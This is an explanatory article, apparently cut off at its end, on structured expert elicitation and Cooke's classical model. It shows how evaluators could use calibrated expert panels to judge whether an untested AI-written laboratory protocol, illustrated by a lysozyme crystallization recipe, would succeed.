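# Structured expert elicitation and calibration weighting for predicting physical outcomes

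## What structured expert elicitation is and when it is needed

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for getting specialists' probabilities for quantities that nobody has measured. An analyst asks every member of a panel the same carefully worded questions, collects the answers as probabilities in a fixed format, and combines them by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Nuclear engineers were the first to use it on a large scale. Volcanologists, climate scientists and public-health agencies took it up later, usually because a decision had to be made before the data were available.

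An evaluator of AI systems can end up in the same position. Suppose a model has written a laboratory protocol, a step-by-step plan for an experiment, that nobody has ever run. If the protocol would work, the model has an ability that calls for stricter safeguards before release. Running it would settle the matter, but might take months, cost more than the evaluator can spend, or be something nobody should attempt. So the evaluator asks people who know the field whether it would work. A new recipe for growing crystals of lysozyme, a protein found in egg white, is a harmless example that shows the difficulty just as well as a dangerous one.

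A show of hands is the quickest way to poll experts, but it doesn't record how confident they are. Suppose seven of ten crystallographers think the recipe would work. If those seven each put its chances at 55% and the other three at 45%, the panel's average is 52%. If the seven are at 95% and the three at 40%, the average is nearly 79%. The vote is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who has to act above some level of risk cannot tell from it which case applies.

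A different problem with grades such as "plausible" or "four out of five" is that no lab result could show them to be wrong. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, separate uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what their words mean. A plausibility grade mixes the two. Grading a protocol step by step adds another problem, which Research Outreach's *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (2021) calls the confidence trap. Anyone can be fairly sure that a die will not show a six on any one throw, yet the chance of at least one six in four throws is about a half. Similarly, a protocol with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed independently of the others, works about 35% of the time, but a reviewer who graded every step "likely fine" could easily call the whole protocol likely to work.

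Committee discussion does not solve the problem either. In a *Nature* article excerpted in Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010), Willy Aspinall, a risk consultant who has advised governments on volcanoes, objected that committees give each expert one vote, as though all were equally informed, equally skilled and free of bias. He added that pressing experts to agree leads to "confusion between consensus and certainty".

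### Degrees of belief, and what makes them good

An elicitation collects subjective probabilities, each of which is one person's degree of belief. For example, a woman who drives to the airport every week might say there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's trip will take under an hour. The 70% describes her state of knowledge, and a choice between two bets can reveal it. In one bet, she wins a prize if the trip takes under an hour. In the other, she wins the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 70 of 100 balls are red. If she has no preference between the bets, her probability is 70%.

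The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its foundation in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rational choice acts as if they held one definite probability for every event. The axioms restrict that probability very little, so a driver who says 70% and a passenger who says 5% can both satisfy them. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, the mathematician Roger Cooke describes his own project as adding scientific restrictions to Savage's account so that people's probabilities no longer all count equally, and the restriction he chose was to test people.

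For a quantity such as travel time, the driver can express her whole state of belief with a few percentiles. A percentile is a value that, in her judgment, the truth has a stated chance of falling below. If her 5th percentile is 40 minutes, her 50th is 50 and her 95th is 80, she sees a 5% chance that the trip takes less than 40 minutes, a 50% chance that it takes less than 50, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 80. She could not work out when to leave for a flight from a best guess of 50 minutes alone. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that best estimates do not suffice when the aim is to quantify uncertainty, because they carry no information about how far off the truth might plausibly be.

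Her percentiles can be checked over twenty trips, but hardly over one. About one trip should fall below her 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. Calibration is how closely the outcomes match these frequencies. If six of the twenty trips fall outside her ranges, she is overconfident, meaning her ranges are too narrow. Chance also plays a part in small samples. Colson and Cooke (2018) calculate in *Expert Elicitation* that even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of seeing three or more outcomes in ten fall outside their ranges.

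A forecast should be informative as well as calibrated. The woman's brother makes the same drive and always gives a range of 35 to 100 minutes. She checks the traffic first, and says 40 to 50 minutes on a quiet Sunday and 75 to 100 on a Friday evening. Both may be right nine times in ten, but her forecasts are more useful because they are more informative, meaning that they concentrate the probability on fewer values. Informativeness only counts alongside calibration, since anyone can give a narrow range that is often wrong.

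### The classical model in outline

The target question is the one the decision depends on. For the lysozyme recipe, it might be how many of 20 runs, each a single attempt under stated conditions, would give crystals of a certain size within a week. To test the experts, the analyst uses seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. These could be about the results of other crystallization recipes that a laboratory has tried but not yet published. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better than anyone else on them and their scores on them do not predict their scores in their own field.

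A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke use as their case, included both kinds of question. Before the official figures came out, nine experts answered 13 seed questions on matters such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. They also answered 41 target questions. Many of these were about what the lakes would have been like if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean shipping, so the answers can never be checked.

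Cooke's classical model is the best-tested way of using seed questions. Each expert gives percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th, for every seed and target question. The analyst compares the seed answers with the true values (realizations) and scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get zero weight. For each target question, the analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst can average the seed answers in the same way, score the result like another expert, and compare it with an equal-weight average. The model is called classical because scoring an expert resembles hypothesis testing in classical statistics.

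The method aims for "rational consensus". According to Cooke and Goossens (2007), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, this means that the parties commit to the procedure before they know its result, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show which condition of good scientific practice the procedure broke. They list four conditions: reviewers can reproduce everything, performance is measured to control quality, the scoring rewards honest answers, and nobody prejudges an expert. The experts don't have to agree with each other, and ought to disagree when the science is unfinished. Those who receive zero weight may still think they were right.

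Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the target. Cooke says in *Building on Foundations* that someone raises this objection at virtually every application. His standard reply is to ask whether they would give equal weight on the target to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was wildly overconfident. Most people would not. But this reply works only if the seeds resemble the target closely enough. Cooke and Goossens accept this when they advise analysts who cannot find relevant seeds to aim for something more modest than rational consensus, such as a survey of expert opinion.

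### From reactors to volcanoes and ice sheets

The need for structured expert elicitation first arose in nuclear safety. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission studied the consequences of very severe reactor accidents without assigning them a probability. According to a 1957 report, "no one knows now or will ever know" how small that probability was. *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* (Cooke, 2012) explains that, as a result, a safer design made no visible difference to the calculated risk. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was meant to supply the missing probabilities. Where failure records were thin, its team collected and published estimates from 30 experts for 61 components, though with many gaps. The experts' estimates differed enormously. The team then turned them into distributions by a method that outsiders could not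 follow, and in 1979 a review panel created by Congress concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties. The panel nonetheless endorsed the use of structured expert judgment.

The regulator's next large study, NUREG-1150, dealt with what happens inside the containment building once the reactor vessel has failed. Reviewers strongly criticized the 1987 draft. For the final version, published around 1990, the analysts chose experts by a documented process, trained them in probability and asked them for probability distributions instead of single numbers. They asked only about things that someone could in principle observe, because the physics was in dispute and an expert cannot sensibly put a probability on a parameter in a model that he or she rejects. Nobody checked whether the trained experts were good at judging probabilities, and the analysts gave them all equal weight.

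By then, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988), in *Calibration and information in expert resolution; a classical approach*, had proposed the missing step of scoring experts against known values. Cooke set out the full theory in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). A joint European and US programme on the consequences of nuclear accidents, which ran from 1990 to 2000, applied the method on a scale that few later studies could afford. In it, 69 experts in nine panels assessed 2,036 quantities, at a cost of $7 million in 2010 prices.

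That programme also bears on a disagreement about whether to combine experts' judgements. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion, whose 1990 book on uncertainty is a standard reference, advise analysts to find out why experts differ and, if the difference remains, to present every view. Cooke replies that in the joint programme one panel's output fed the next, so keeping the experts separate would have required 67 million calculations. This argument is strong for long chains of models but much weaker for a single bench protocol, where an evaluator can read ten separate answers. The evaluator must still reach one decision, though, and will weight the ten answers in doing so, even if the weights are never written down.

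In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for months because of a volcanic eruption that never fully developed, while scientists argued with each other in front of the press. With that episode in mind, Aspinall and a colleague suggested in 1994 that volcanologists adopt the classical model, which was already in use for risk assessment at the European Space Agency. A year later, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after about 400 years. According to *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006), the team there became the first to use a formal elicitation in a volcanic emergency. The group could give the authorities useful guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion.

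Most of the germs that cause food-borne disease also reach people through water, animals or other people, so it is hard to say how much illness food itself causes. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* used the classical model to estimate how much each route contributes in 14 regions of the world, for 18 infectious diseases and for lead. Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, did similar work in the United States with 48 experts and 33 pathogens.

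The ice-sheet studies have probably drawn the most public attention. Scientists struggle to project with physical models how fast Greenland and Antarctica will lose ice, so 22 experts gave their percentiles at two workshops in 2018. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* reports that under high emissions a global rise of more than two metres by 2100 lies within the 90% range. Two metres is over twice the upper figure in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies since 2006, on subjects as varied as airport safety and Asian carp.

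### When to elicit, and when to run the protocol

Cooke and Goossens place expert elicitation between questions that measurement has already settled, such as the speed of light, and questions on which there is no scientific expertise, such as the inclinations of a god. The toxicity of a new substance in humans lies in between. It could be measured in principle, but the experiment would be unethical. Experts can instead reason from animal data. Colson and Cooke add that elicitation is unnecessary where good records exist and people agree on how to project them forward, and that it may not be worth the effort if the answer would hardly change the decision. They also note that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

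Structured expert elicitation is well suited to a protocol that is too dangerous to run. Like the volcano and the ice sheet, such a protocol has a physical outcome, with related measurements to reason from and little or no direct data. But the outcome also depends partly on human behaviour, since the same protocol can succeed when a practised experimenter runs it and fail when a beginner does. Experts who aren't told who will run it therefore have to guess partly at that person's skill.

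Laboratory results often arrive within weeks, whereas a prediction about the year 2100 can't be checked until then, so running the experiment is a serious alternative to elicitation. Goossens and Cooke put the total effort for past studies at between one person-month and one person-year, with each expert giving anything from a few hours to a week. If a technician could try the lysozyme recipe in a fortnight, the evaluator should do that instead of convening a panel. Elicitation makes sense for protocols that are unsafe, slow or expensive to run, and perhaps also when a model has written several hundred protocols and the laboratory has time to test only a dozen.

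Bench experiments are quick, which also makes it easier to find out whether the experts were right. Hanea and Nane rate predictions within the experts' own subject as the most desirable seed questions, but concede that analysts can seldom get them. An evaluator can create such questions by commissioning new runs of harmless protocols and collecting the experts' percentiles before the results come in. The same runs would directly test whether skill on seed questions carries over to targets, which most classical-model studies could not test because the outcomes of their targets were never observed. The test would cover only protocols that somebody was willing to run. For the others, the evaluator still has to argue that the harmless protocols are a fair guide.

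## Turning "would it work?" into a question experts can answer

If an evaluator asks ten crystallographers whether the lysozyme recipe would work, they may answer ten different questions. One imagines her best technician adjusting the recipe for a month, and another imagines a student who follows it once. One counts a haze of tiny needles as a success, while another wants a single crystal large enough for X-ray work. Their probabilities would differ even if they agreed on all the chemistry, and the average would not be the probability of any one event.

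To avoid this, the evaluator has to describe an experiment that somebody could carry out with enough time and money, in enough detail that its result would settle the question. The success criterion comes first, and it needs a measurement, a threshold and a date, for example at least one crystal 0.1 millimetres long after seven days. It also matters who measures, because someone who hopes the recipe works may count borderline crystals as successes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set a measurable criterion for every task in their trial with novices and had the results judged blind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

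The evaluator must also say whether a technician, a novice or a robot carries out the protocol. A pipetting robot repeats each movement exactly but carries on when a solution turns cloudy, unless someone has programmed it to check. Experts mostly know their own laboratories, so they have to extrapolate to other operators. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, tested a similar kind of extrapolation in a simulated treatment problem and concluded that extrapolating to a different population was unlikely to make judgements more biased. This is mildly reassuring, but a crystallographer who has not watched a beginner work for twenty years probably has a harder task than the study's participants did.

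The question should define materials, time and the number of attempts just as carefully. If twenty runs all use the same bottle of bad buffer, they will all fail, so the question should specify whether each run starts from fresh solutions. It should also state whether a run still counts if the power goes off halfway through.

Whether the experimenter may troubleshoot changes the question more than any other condition. If they may alter the recipe after a failure, the result also depends on their ability to repair it, perhaps with the AI model's help. An evaluator might care about the recipe on its own, which shows what the model can design, or the recipe with repairs, which comes closer to what somebody could achieve with the model. A panel can answer both, as long as they are separate questions.

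For the lysozyme recipe without repairs, the full question might read:

> A technician with two years' experience of protein crystallization follows the attached recipe 20 times, starting each run from fresh solutions. She does not change the recipe or ask anyone for help. A run succeeds if, after seven days, a colleague who does not know where the recipe came from finds a crystal at least 0.1 millimetres long. How many of the 20 runs will succeed? Please give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

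Carefully worded questions can still be ambiguous. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe an elicitation for the Australian Department of Defence about an aircraft it was considering, which they call the Skua. For each target question, experts supposed that a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size had lost a certain number of Skuas to some cause, such as inexperienced crews. They then estimated how many Australia would lose to that cause, all else being equal. The experts found the format intuitive, but their discussion showed that some questions had more than one meaning. One had two equally valid readings, so the analysts split it in two.

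The lysozyme question has a similar gap. Salt crystals can grow in the same drops and look much like protein crystals, so the wording should specify "protein crystal" and how the colleague is to tell the difference. Hanea and Nane recommend catching such problems with a dry run, in which one or two specialists comment on every question before the panel sees it.

### Three formats

The simplest format is a single probability that one run will succeed. It is easy to understand and close to what the evaluator wants to know, but it doesn't show how sure the expert is about the success rate. An expert who is certain that the recipe works in half of all runs would answer 50%, and so would one who has no idea of the success rate and thinks every count from 0 to 20 successes in 20 runs is equally likely. If asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the number of successes in 20 runs, the first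 would say 6, 10 and 14, and the second 1, 10 and 19.

A yes-or-no answer also fits badly with the classical model, because a single probability has no percentiles for the true value to fall between. Cooke proposed a version of the model for discrete events, but Hanea and Nane report that it has had few applications, needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores, and is not included in Excalibur, the model's standard software. Other rules can score yes-or-no forecasts, but they also need many results to separate skill from luck.

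In the second format, the experts predict a measured quantity, and the analyst calculates the chance that it reaches the threshold for success. Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the length of the largest crystal are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40 millimetres. The classical model spreads probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles. The 0.1-millimetre threshold lies about 62% of the way from 0.02 to 0.15, so the probability of falling short is 5% plus 62% of 45%, or about 33%. The expert therefore gives the recipe about a 67% chance of success. If the evaluator later decides that 0.05 millimetres would do, the analyst can calculate the new chance, about 85%, without asking the expert again. The even spread is a convention, so the result is most trustworthy when the threshold is close to a percentile the expert gave.

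The third format is the count of successes in 20 runs. Like crystal length, the count falls into one of the expert's four ranges, so it can serve for both seeds and targets. The laboratory can also observe it, unlike a "true" success rate.

Small counts cause some trouble because the model treats every quantity as continuous. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert whose median is one diseased reef out of ten. The only lower number available for the 5th percentile is zero, but on a continuous scale that would mean a one in twenty chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. Twenty runs allow more possible counts than ten reefs do, but an expert who expects only one success will have the same problem. For recipes that probably fail, a measured quantity is often better, provided it still varies among failures. The amount of protein left in solution varies even when no crystal forms, unlike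 crystal length. It drops as crystals grow, although it also drops when the protein comes out as a shapeless sludge.

Hanea and Nane want the seed and target questions in exactly the same format, and they rule out mixing discrete and continuous questions. The Skua team's target questions were about numbers of aircraft, but their first ten seed questions were about ratios, and some experts could not tell whether to give A relative to B or B relative to A. The team had to switch to counts for the second round of estimates. After the conversion, two of the seeds turned out to cover the same quantity, so the analysts dropped one.

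Another way to obtain the percentiles is to ask, as Hemming and colleagues did, for the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. They then stretched or shrank each range to 90% confidence. If an expert gives 4 to 14 successes with a best estimate of 10, and is 70% confident, the distance from the best estimate to each end is multiplied by 90/70, which makes the range about 2.3 to 15.1. According to Hemming and colleagues, this wording produces less overconfidence than asking directly for a 90% range. The conversion assumes that the expert's uncertainty has a simple shape, so experts should see the converted range and be able to correct it.

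### A flaw in the design repeats in every run

A recipe can fail because it is wrong or because of bad luck, and more attempts help only against bad luck. A recipe that calls for a salt concentration at which lysozyme stays dissolved will fail every time. A sound recipe will sometimes fail because a drop dries out or a sample gets shaken.

Suppose an expert thinks the recipe is equally likely to have a fatal flaw, with a success rate of 0, or to be sound, with a success rate of 0.5. The expert's probability that a single run succeeds is the mean rate, 0.25. The chance of at least one success in five runs is 0 if the recipe is flawed and 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 if it is sound, so the expert's probability is the average of the two, 0.48. Treating 0.25 as the rate for all five runs would wrongly give 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

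| Number of runs | Chance of at least one success | Chance if 0.25 were the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

The shortcut goes wrong because it keeps the chance of success at 0.25 for every run, even after earlier runs have failed. One failed run raises the probability that the recipe is flawed from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the chance that the next run succeeds from 0.25 to 0.17. After two failures, that chance is 0.10.

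Whenever the success rate is uncertain, treating its mean as the true rate overstates the chance of at least one success in several runs. Evaluators often care about this chance, since someone patient may need only one success. The same mistake understates the chance that every run succeeds. In the example, all five runs succeed with probability 0.016, about sixteen times the value calculated from the mean.

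Troubleshooting matters here because it is the only way to overcome a flaw. If the technician has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the flaw before the five runs begin, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.48 to 0.73. Fifteen more runs of the unchanged recipe would raise it only to 0.50.

Experts can easily leave the flaw out of their ranges. Bojke and colleagues warn that people drawing on their own experience may report variability, meaning how much outcomes differ from case to case, when the analyst wants their uncertainty. A crystallographer who has spent years running published recipes knows how much the number of successes varies when a recipe is sound. She might answer 6, 10 and 14 for the AI's recipe, forgetting that nobody has shown it to work. Before she gives her percentiles, the analyst can ask her how the whole batch might fail.

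If she does include an even chance of a flaw, her percentiles become 0, 0 and 13. The classical model cannot use two equal percentiles. An analyst could separate them by a tiny amount, which Hanea and Nane say is what usually happens, but the model would then spread 45% of the probability evenly between 0 and 13. Because three percentiles cannot describe a belief with peaks at zero and ten, the model would give about a 17% chance of between one and five successes, when she thinks the chance is about 1%.

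Experts can express such beliefs better by distributing chips among preset ranges. Someone with 20 chips, for example, could put ten on zero successes and the rest around ten successes. In their experiments, Bojke and colleagues found this about as accurate as asking for percentiles. The classical model would still score percentiles, but the analyst could use the chips to see when those percentiles are misleading. A quicker check is to ask each expert, as an unscored question, for the probability that all 20 runs fail.

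### Multiplying the steps

The analyst could divide the recipe into steps, ask experts for the probability that each step succeeds, and multiply those probabilities. With five independent steps, the overall probability is 0.59 if each step has a 0.9 chance of success and 0.33 if each has a 0.8 chance. A difference that an expert would hardly notice when judging one step therefore nearly halves the result.

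Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is always correct if each probability is conditional on the success of all the earlier steps. For the third step, the expert answers "if the first two steps have succeeded, how likely is this one to succeed?" The product is wrong when experts judge each step on its own and the steps share a cause, such as the skill of the person at the bench.

For example, suppose the technician is equally likely to be practised, with a 0.95 chance of success at every step, or clumsy, with a 0.65 chance. Each step on its own then has a 0.8 chance of success, and multiplying the five chances gives 0.33. But a practised technician completes all five steps with probability 0.77 and a clumsy one with probability 0.12, so the overall chance is 0.44. Conditional questions would lead to the same figure if answered correctly. Each completed step makes it more likely that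 the technician is practised, so the correct answers are 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, a sequence few people would come up with unaided. Without any information about how the steps depend on each other, five steps at 0.8 are compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

An expert's errors can share a cause too. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. A reviewer who underestimates technicians will rate every step too low, and multiplying her estimates compounds the error. If she gives each of five steps a probability of 0.8 when the true value is 0.9, her overall estimate is 0.33 instead of 0.59.

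The list of steps may itself be wrong. The product of the steps' probabilities is too low if the experimenter can repeat a failed step or work around it, and too high if nobody thought to list a step, such as the protein surviving delivery in a warm van.

### What psychologists have found about decomposing

All 16 sets of elicitation guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed recommend breaking complicated quantities into simpler ones. This is one of the few points the guidelines agree on, and the reviewers found little evidence for it.

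MacGregor and Armstrong tested the advice with 280 people, who estimated ten quantities either directly or by multiplying parts. Using parts helped a great deal when the number was very large and people had little feeling for it. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, compared with less than 2 for estimates built from parts. Decomposing improved five of the six estimates of this kind but made three of the four estimates of smaller numbers worse. The average error for annual immigration from Argentina grew from a factor of about 5 to a factor of 47, partly because the parts were no easier to guess than the total. A 40% chance of crystals is much more like the smaller numbers, though a one-in-a-million chance would not be.

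*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments on probability judgements, with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students judged each probability either directly or from a related event, as someone might work out the chance of rain from the chance that a weather front arrives and the chance of rain with and without it. The indirect answers were more accurate and changed less when the students took the questionnaire again. The paper's explanation is that combining several judgements cancels random errors and makes answers less extreme. Errors do tend to cancel in a weighted average like the rain calculation, but multiplying the probabilities of a recipe's steps involves no averaging, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether it helps.

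*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review posted on a forum, looked for tests of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and found almost no direct evidence. It cites several writers who argue that the method reliably gives probabilities that are too low. It also quotes a warning from a 2006 survey of forecasting research that decomposing can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. The review suggests that four forecasters could run a small experiment in under six hours. An evaluator already commissioning harmless protocols could add one with little extra work, by asking half the panel for the probability of the whole outcome and half for the probabilities of the steps.

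### Whether to ask for the whole or the parts

The evidence favours asking about the whole protocol when the experts have seen many similar protocols succeed and fail. A crystallographer knows how often a new recipe gives usable crystals, but she may never have thought about how often the mixing step succeeds, because most laboratories don't record it. The seed questions can also test how well experts judge whole protocols. Scoring their conditional answers about steps would require seed questions in the same form, because skill at one form may not carry over to the other. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

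Asking about the parts makes more sense when nobody has seen anything like the whole, when the protocol crosses several fields and no one expert can judge all of it, or when the laboratory already has success rates for some steps. Each specialist then needs to know exactly what state the sample is in when their step begins. If one cause affects several steps, it is usually easier to ask about the cause directly. In the technician example, the analyst could ask how likely the technician is to be practised, then how likely success is with a practised technician and with a clumsy one. That takes three questions instead of five, and the overall chance of success is the average of the last two answers, weighted by how likely each kind of technician is.

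Many panels could do both. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six subject specialists and five experienced forecasters for a range for each factor in a risk model, showed them the model's result, and then asked for an "all things considered" estimate of the outcome. Several participants departed from the model's result, but overall their estimates were close to it. This is weak evidence that the multiplication was right, because the participants had just seen the result and had also read Righetti's reasoning.

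Reversing the order would be more informative. The experts would first give their percentiles for the whole protocol in private, then answer the conditional questions, and only then see the product of their conditional probabilities. If an expert gives the whole protocol a 60% chance but her probabilities for the steps multiply to 33%, the analyst can ask whether she judged each step assuming the earlier ones had worked, and whether she was allowing for repairs that the question forbids. She can then revise whichever answer she trusts less.

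## Choosing the panel and writing the seed questions

The panel for the lysozyme recipe needs people who together know the different ways it could fail. Someone who designs crystallization experiments would notice a salt concentration that keeps the protein dissolved. Someone who sets up drops every week knows how often they dry out, and an engineer who looks after a pipetting robot knows how badly it handles thick liquids. One person rarely knows all of this; the professor who designs the experiments, for example, may not have set up a drop for fifteen years.

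AI-written protocols have already failed in more than one of these ways. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a group of language models that turns a plain-language request into a protocol and then into code for a laboratory robot. In an experiment to assemble four pieces of DNA, its design for one preparation copied unwanted DNA along with the right piece. Later, bacteria covered plates on which only separate colonies should have grown, probably because the antibiotic had lost its strength and the plates had received too much liquid. A molecular biologist might have caught the design fault by reading the plan, but mainly people who have poured many plates would think of a weak antibiotic.

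Running a sound protocol on a robot instead of by hand can change the result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, compared a standard cloning protocol with a modified one, each run both by people and by a robot. Cloning here means joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, and more colonies mean it worked better. The modification increased the number of colonies 2.39-fold by hand and 2.13-fold with the robot, but the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies as those prepared by hand. An expert used to working by hand could predict the improvement well and still overestimate the robot's colony count about tenfold.

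Recruiting biologists who can also program is only a partial solution. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming. One task was to write a script that makes a pipetting robot join pieces of DNA. The nine people who completed it had up to five hours each and scored 0.20 out of 1 on average. Across the benchmark's tasks, the experts made mistakes in both biology and programming.

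In the classical model every expert answers every question, so the robot engineer has to judge the chemistry too. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, for problems that span several disciplines, if the budget allows. For a single protocol, it is simpler to let the experts tell each other what they know about the recipe and then answer in private. Strong personalities can dominate such a discussion, so the analyst should ask everyone not to share their estimates.

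### How many experts, and which ones

A typical panel has about eleven members. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 studies since 2006, with a total of 530 experts and 580 seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports panels of 4 to 77 experts in the studies up to 2006 and 4 to 21 in the 33 later studies.

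The main reason to avoid very small panels is that many experts are poorly calibrated. In the 33 later studies, only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, a common threshold for acceptable calibration. If each expert independently had an 87 in 320 chance of passing, a panel of four would have no well-calibrated member 28% of the time, and a panel of eleven only 3% of the time. But Colson and Cooke report that about a fifth of the studies had no well-calibrated expert. This suggests that experts on the same panel tend to be poorly calibrated together, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks or because the seed questions misled all of them. Adding more people with the same background would not help much.

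A large crowd is not a safe substitute for a good panel. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that the percentage errors of experts' best guesses have very fat tails, meaning that a few guesses are wrong by enormous factors. One such guess can shift the average of fifty, so the average may not settle near the truth as the panel grows.

Seniority is a poor guide to calibration when choosing a panel. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance on questions whose answers the analysts knew. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them gave combined forecasts with unacceptably poor calibration. All nine experts in the Great Lakes study had strong credentials, yet their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion.

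Every one of these people was a specialist, so none of this shows that knowledge of the field is unnecessary. An evaluator should recruit people with the relevant kinds of knowledge, then use the seed questions to find out which of them are good at expressing uncertainty. The Great Lakes team found its experts by searching the literature and asking senior researchers for names, and recruited academics, consultants and government scientists. For a bench protocol, the same search would miss many of the best candidates, because technicians who run experiments every day seldom publish. A core-facility manager who has seen hundreds of other people's protocols fail may be more useful on the panel than another professor.

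Experts should also disclose their conflicts of interest, usually on the consent form. An employee of the company that built the model gains if the panel thinks the model's protocol would fail, since the model could then go on sale with fewer safeguards. A competitor's employee, or a researcher whose funding depends on concern about AI, may gain from the opposite answer. The scoring offers little protection against this because it rewards honest answers on the seed questions, and an expert who can tell which questions are seeds could answer those honestly but slant their answers to the targets. Mixing seeds and targets in random order makes this harder, especially when the seeds are about experiments not yet run, because those look just like targets.

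Anyone who helped write the seed questions or knows the results cannot serve on the panel. In a small field, this may rule out the laboratory that supplied the data.

### Training in percentiles

Most scientists have never had to give a 5th percentile. A crystallographer may give the lowest value she can imagine, which makes her ranges too wide, or the lowest value she would see in a normal week, which makes them too narrow. The analyst therefore starts with practice questions, shows the true answers, and discusses how many fell outside the experts' ranges. Hanea and Nane note that some analysts take these questions from the experts' own field, while others use a topic like the weather so that everyone concentrates on expressing uncertainty. It can also help to ask about frequencies, because "If you saw twenty recipes like this one, in how many would fewer than four runs succeed?" is easier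 to answer than a request for a percentile.

Cooke's original procedure was a private interview with each expert. Later studies have also used video calls or workshops lasting half a day to three days. The choice depends partly on whether the answers to the seed questions already exist. If they do, experts should answer with the analyst present, because looking up an answer or calling a colleague would spoil the test. If the experiments have not been run, experts can work alone because there are no answers to look up. In either case, they may consult background literature that does not contain the answers.

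### What makes a good seed question

A seed question should require the same kind of thinking as the target. Cooke and colleagues reproduce a good example from an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Experts were told that inspectors tested 11,277 raw ground beef samples from 1,193 establishments in 2016, and were asked how many were positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. Few experts would know that number, but they could estimate it from how common the bacterium is in cattle, how meat becomes contaminated and how sensitive the tests are. Asking when lysozyme was first crystallized would only test memory.

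Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by timing. They prefer questions from the same field as the target whose answers are not yet known. For a target about the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, the analyst could ask in November about the share in recent years that an official report will cover in December. Past results from the same field and future results from a related field are both reasonably good, and past results from a related field are the last resort.

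It is not always obvious whether a seed question comes from the same field as the target or a nearby one. Counts of *Salmonella* infections in individual Dutch provinces are same-field seeds if the target concerns those provinces, but only nearby ones if it concerns the whole country. In another study, a parasite had just appeared in a new species of oyster and no same-field data existed, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. For an AI-written lysozyme recipe, the equivalent seeds would be about a human-written recipe for lysozyme and an AI-written recipe for another protein. Each differs from the target in a way that could matter, so it makes sense to include both.

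Here are four possible seeds, all in the same format as the lysozyme target.

| Seed question | Field and timing |
|---|---|
| Next month a technician will follow an AI-written recipe for crystals of thaumatin, a sweet-tasting plant protein, 20 times. How many runs will give a crystal at least 0.1 millimetres long within seven days? | Same field, future result |
| Last spring a teaching laboratory ran a textbook lysozyme recipe 20 times. How many runs gave a crystal at least 0.1 millimetres long within seven days? | Same field, past result |
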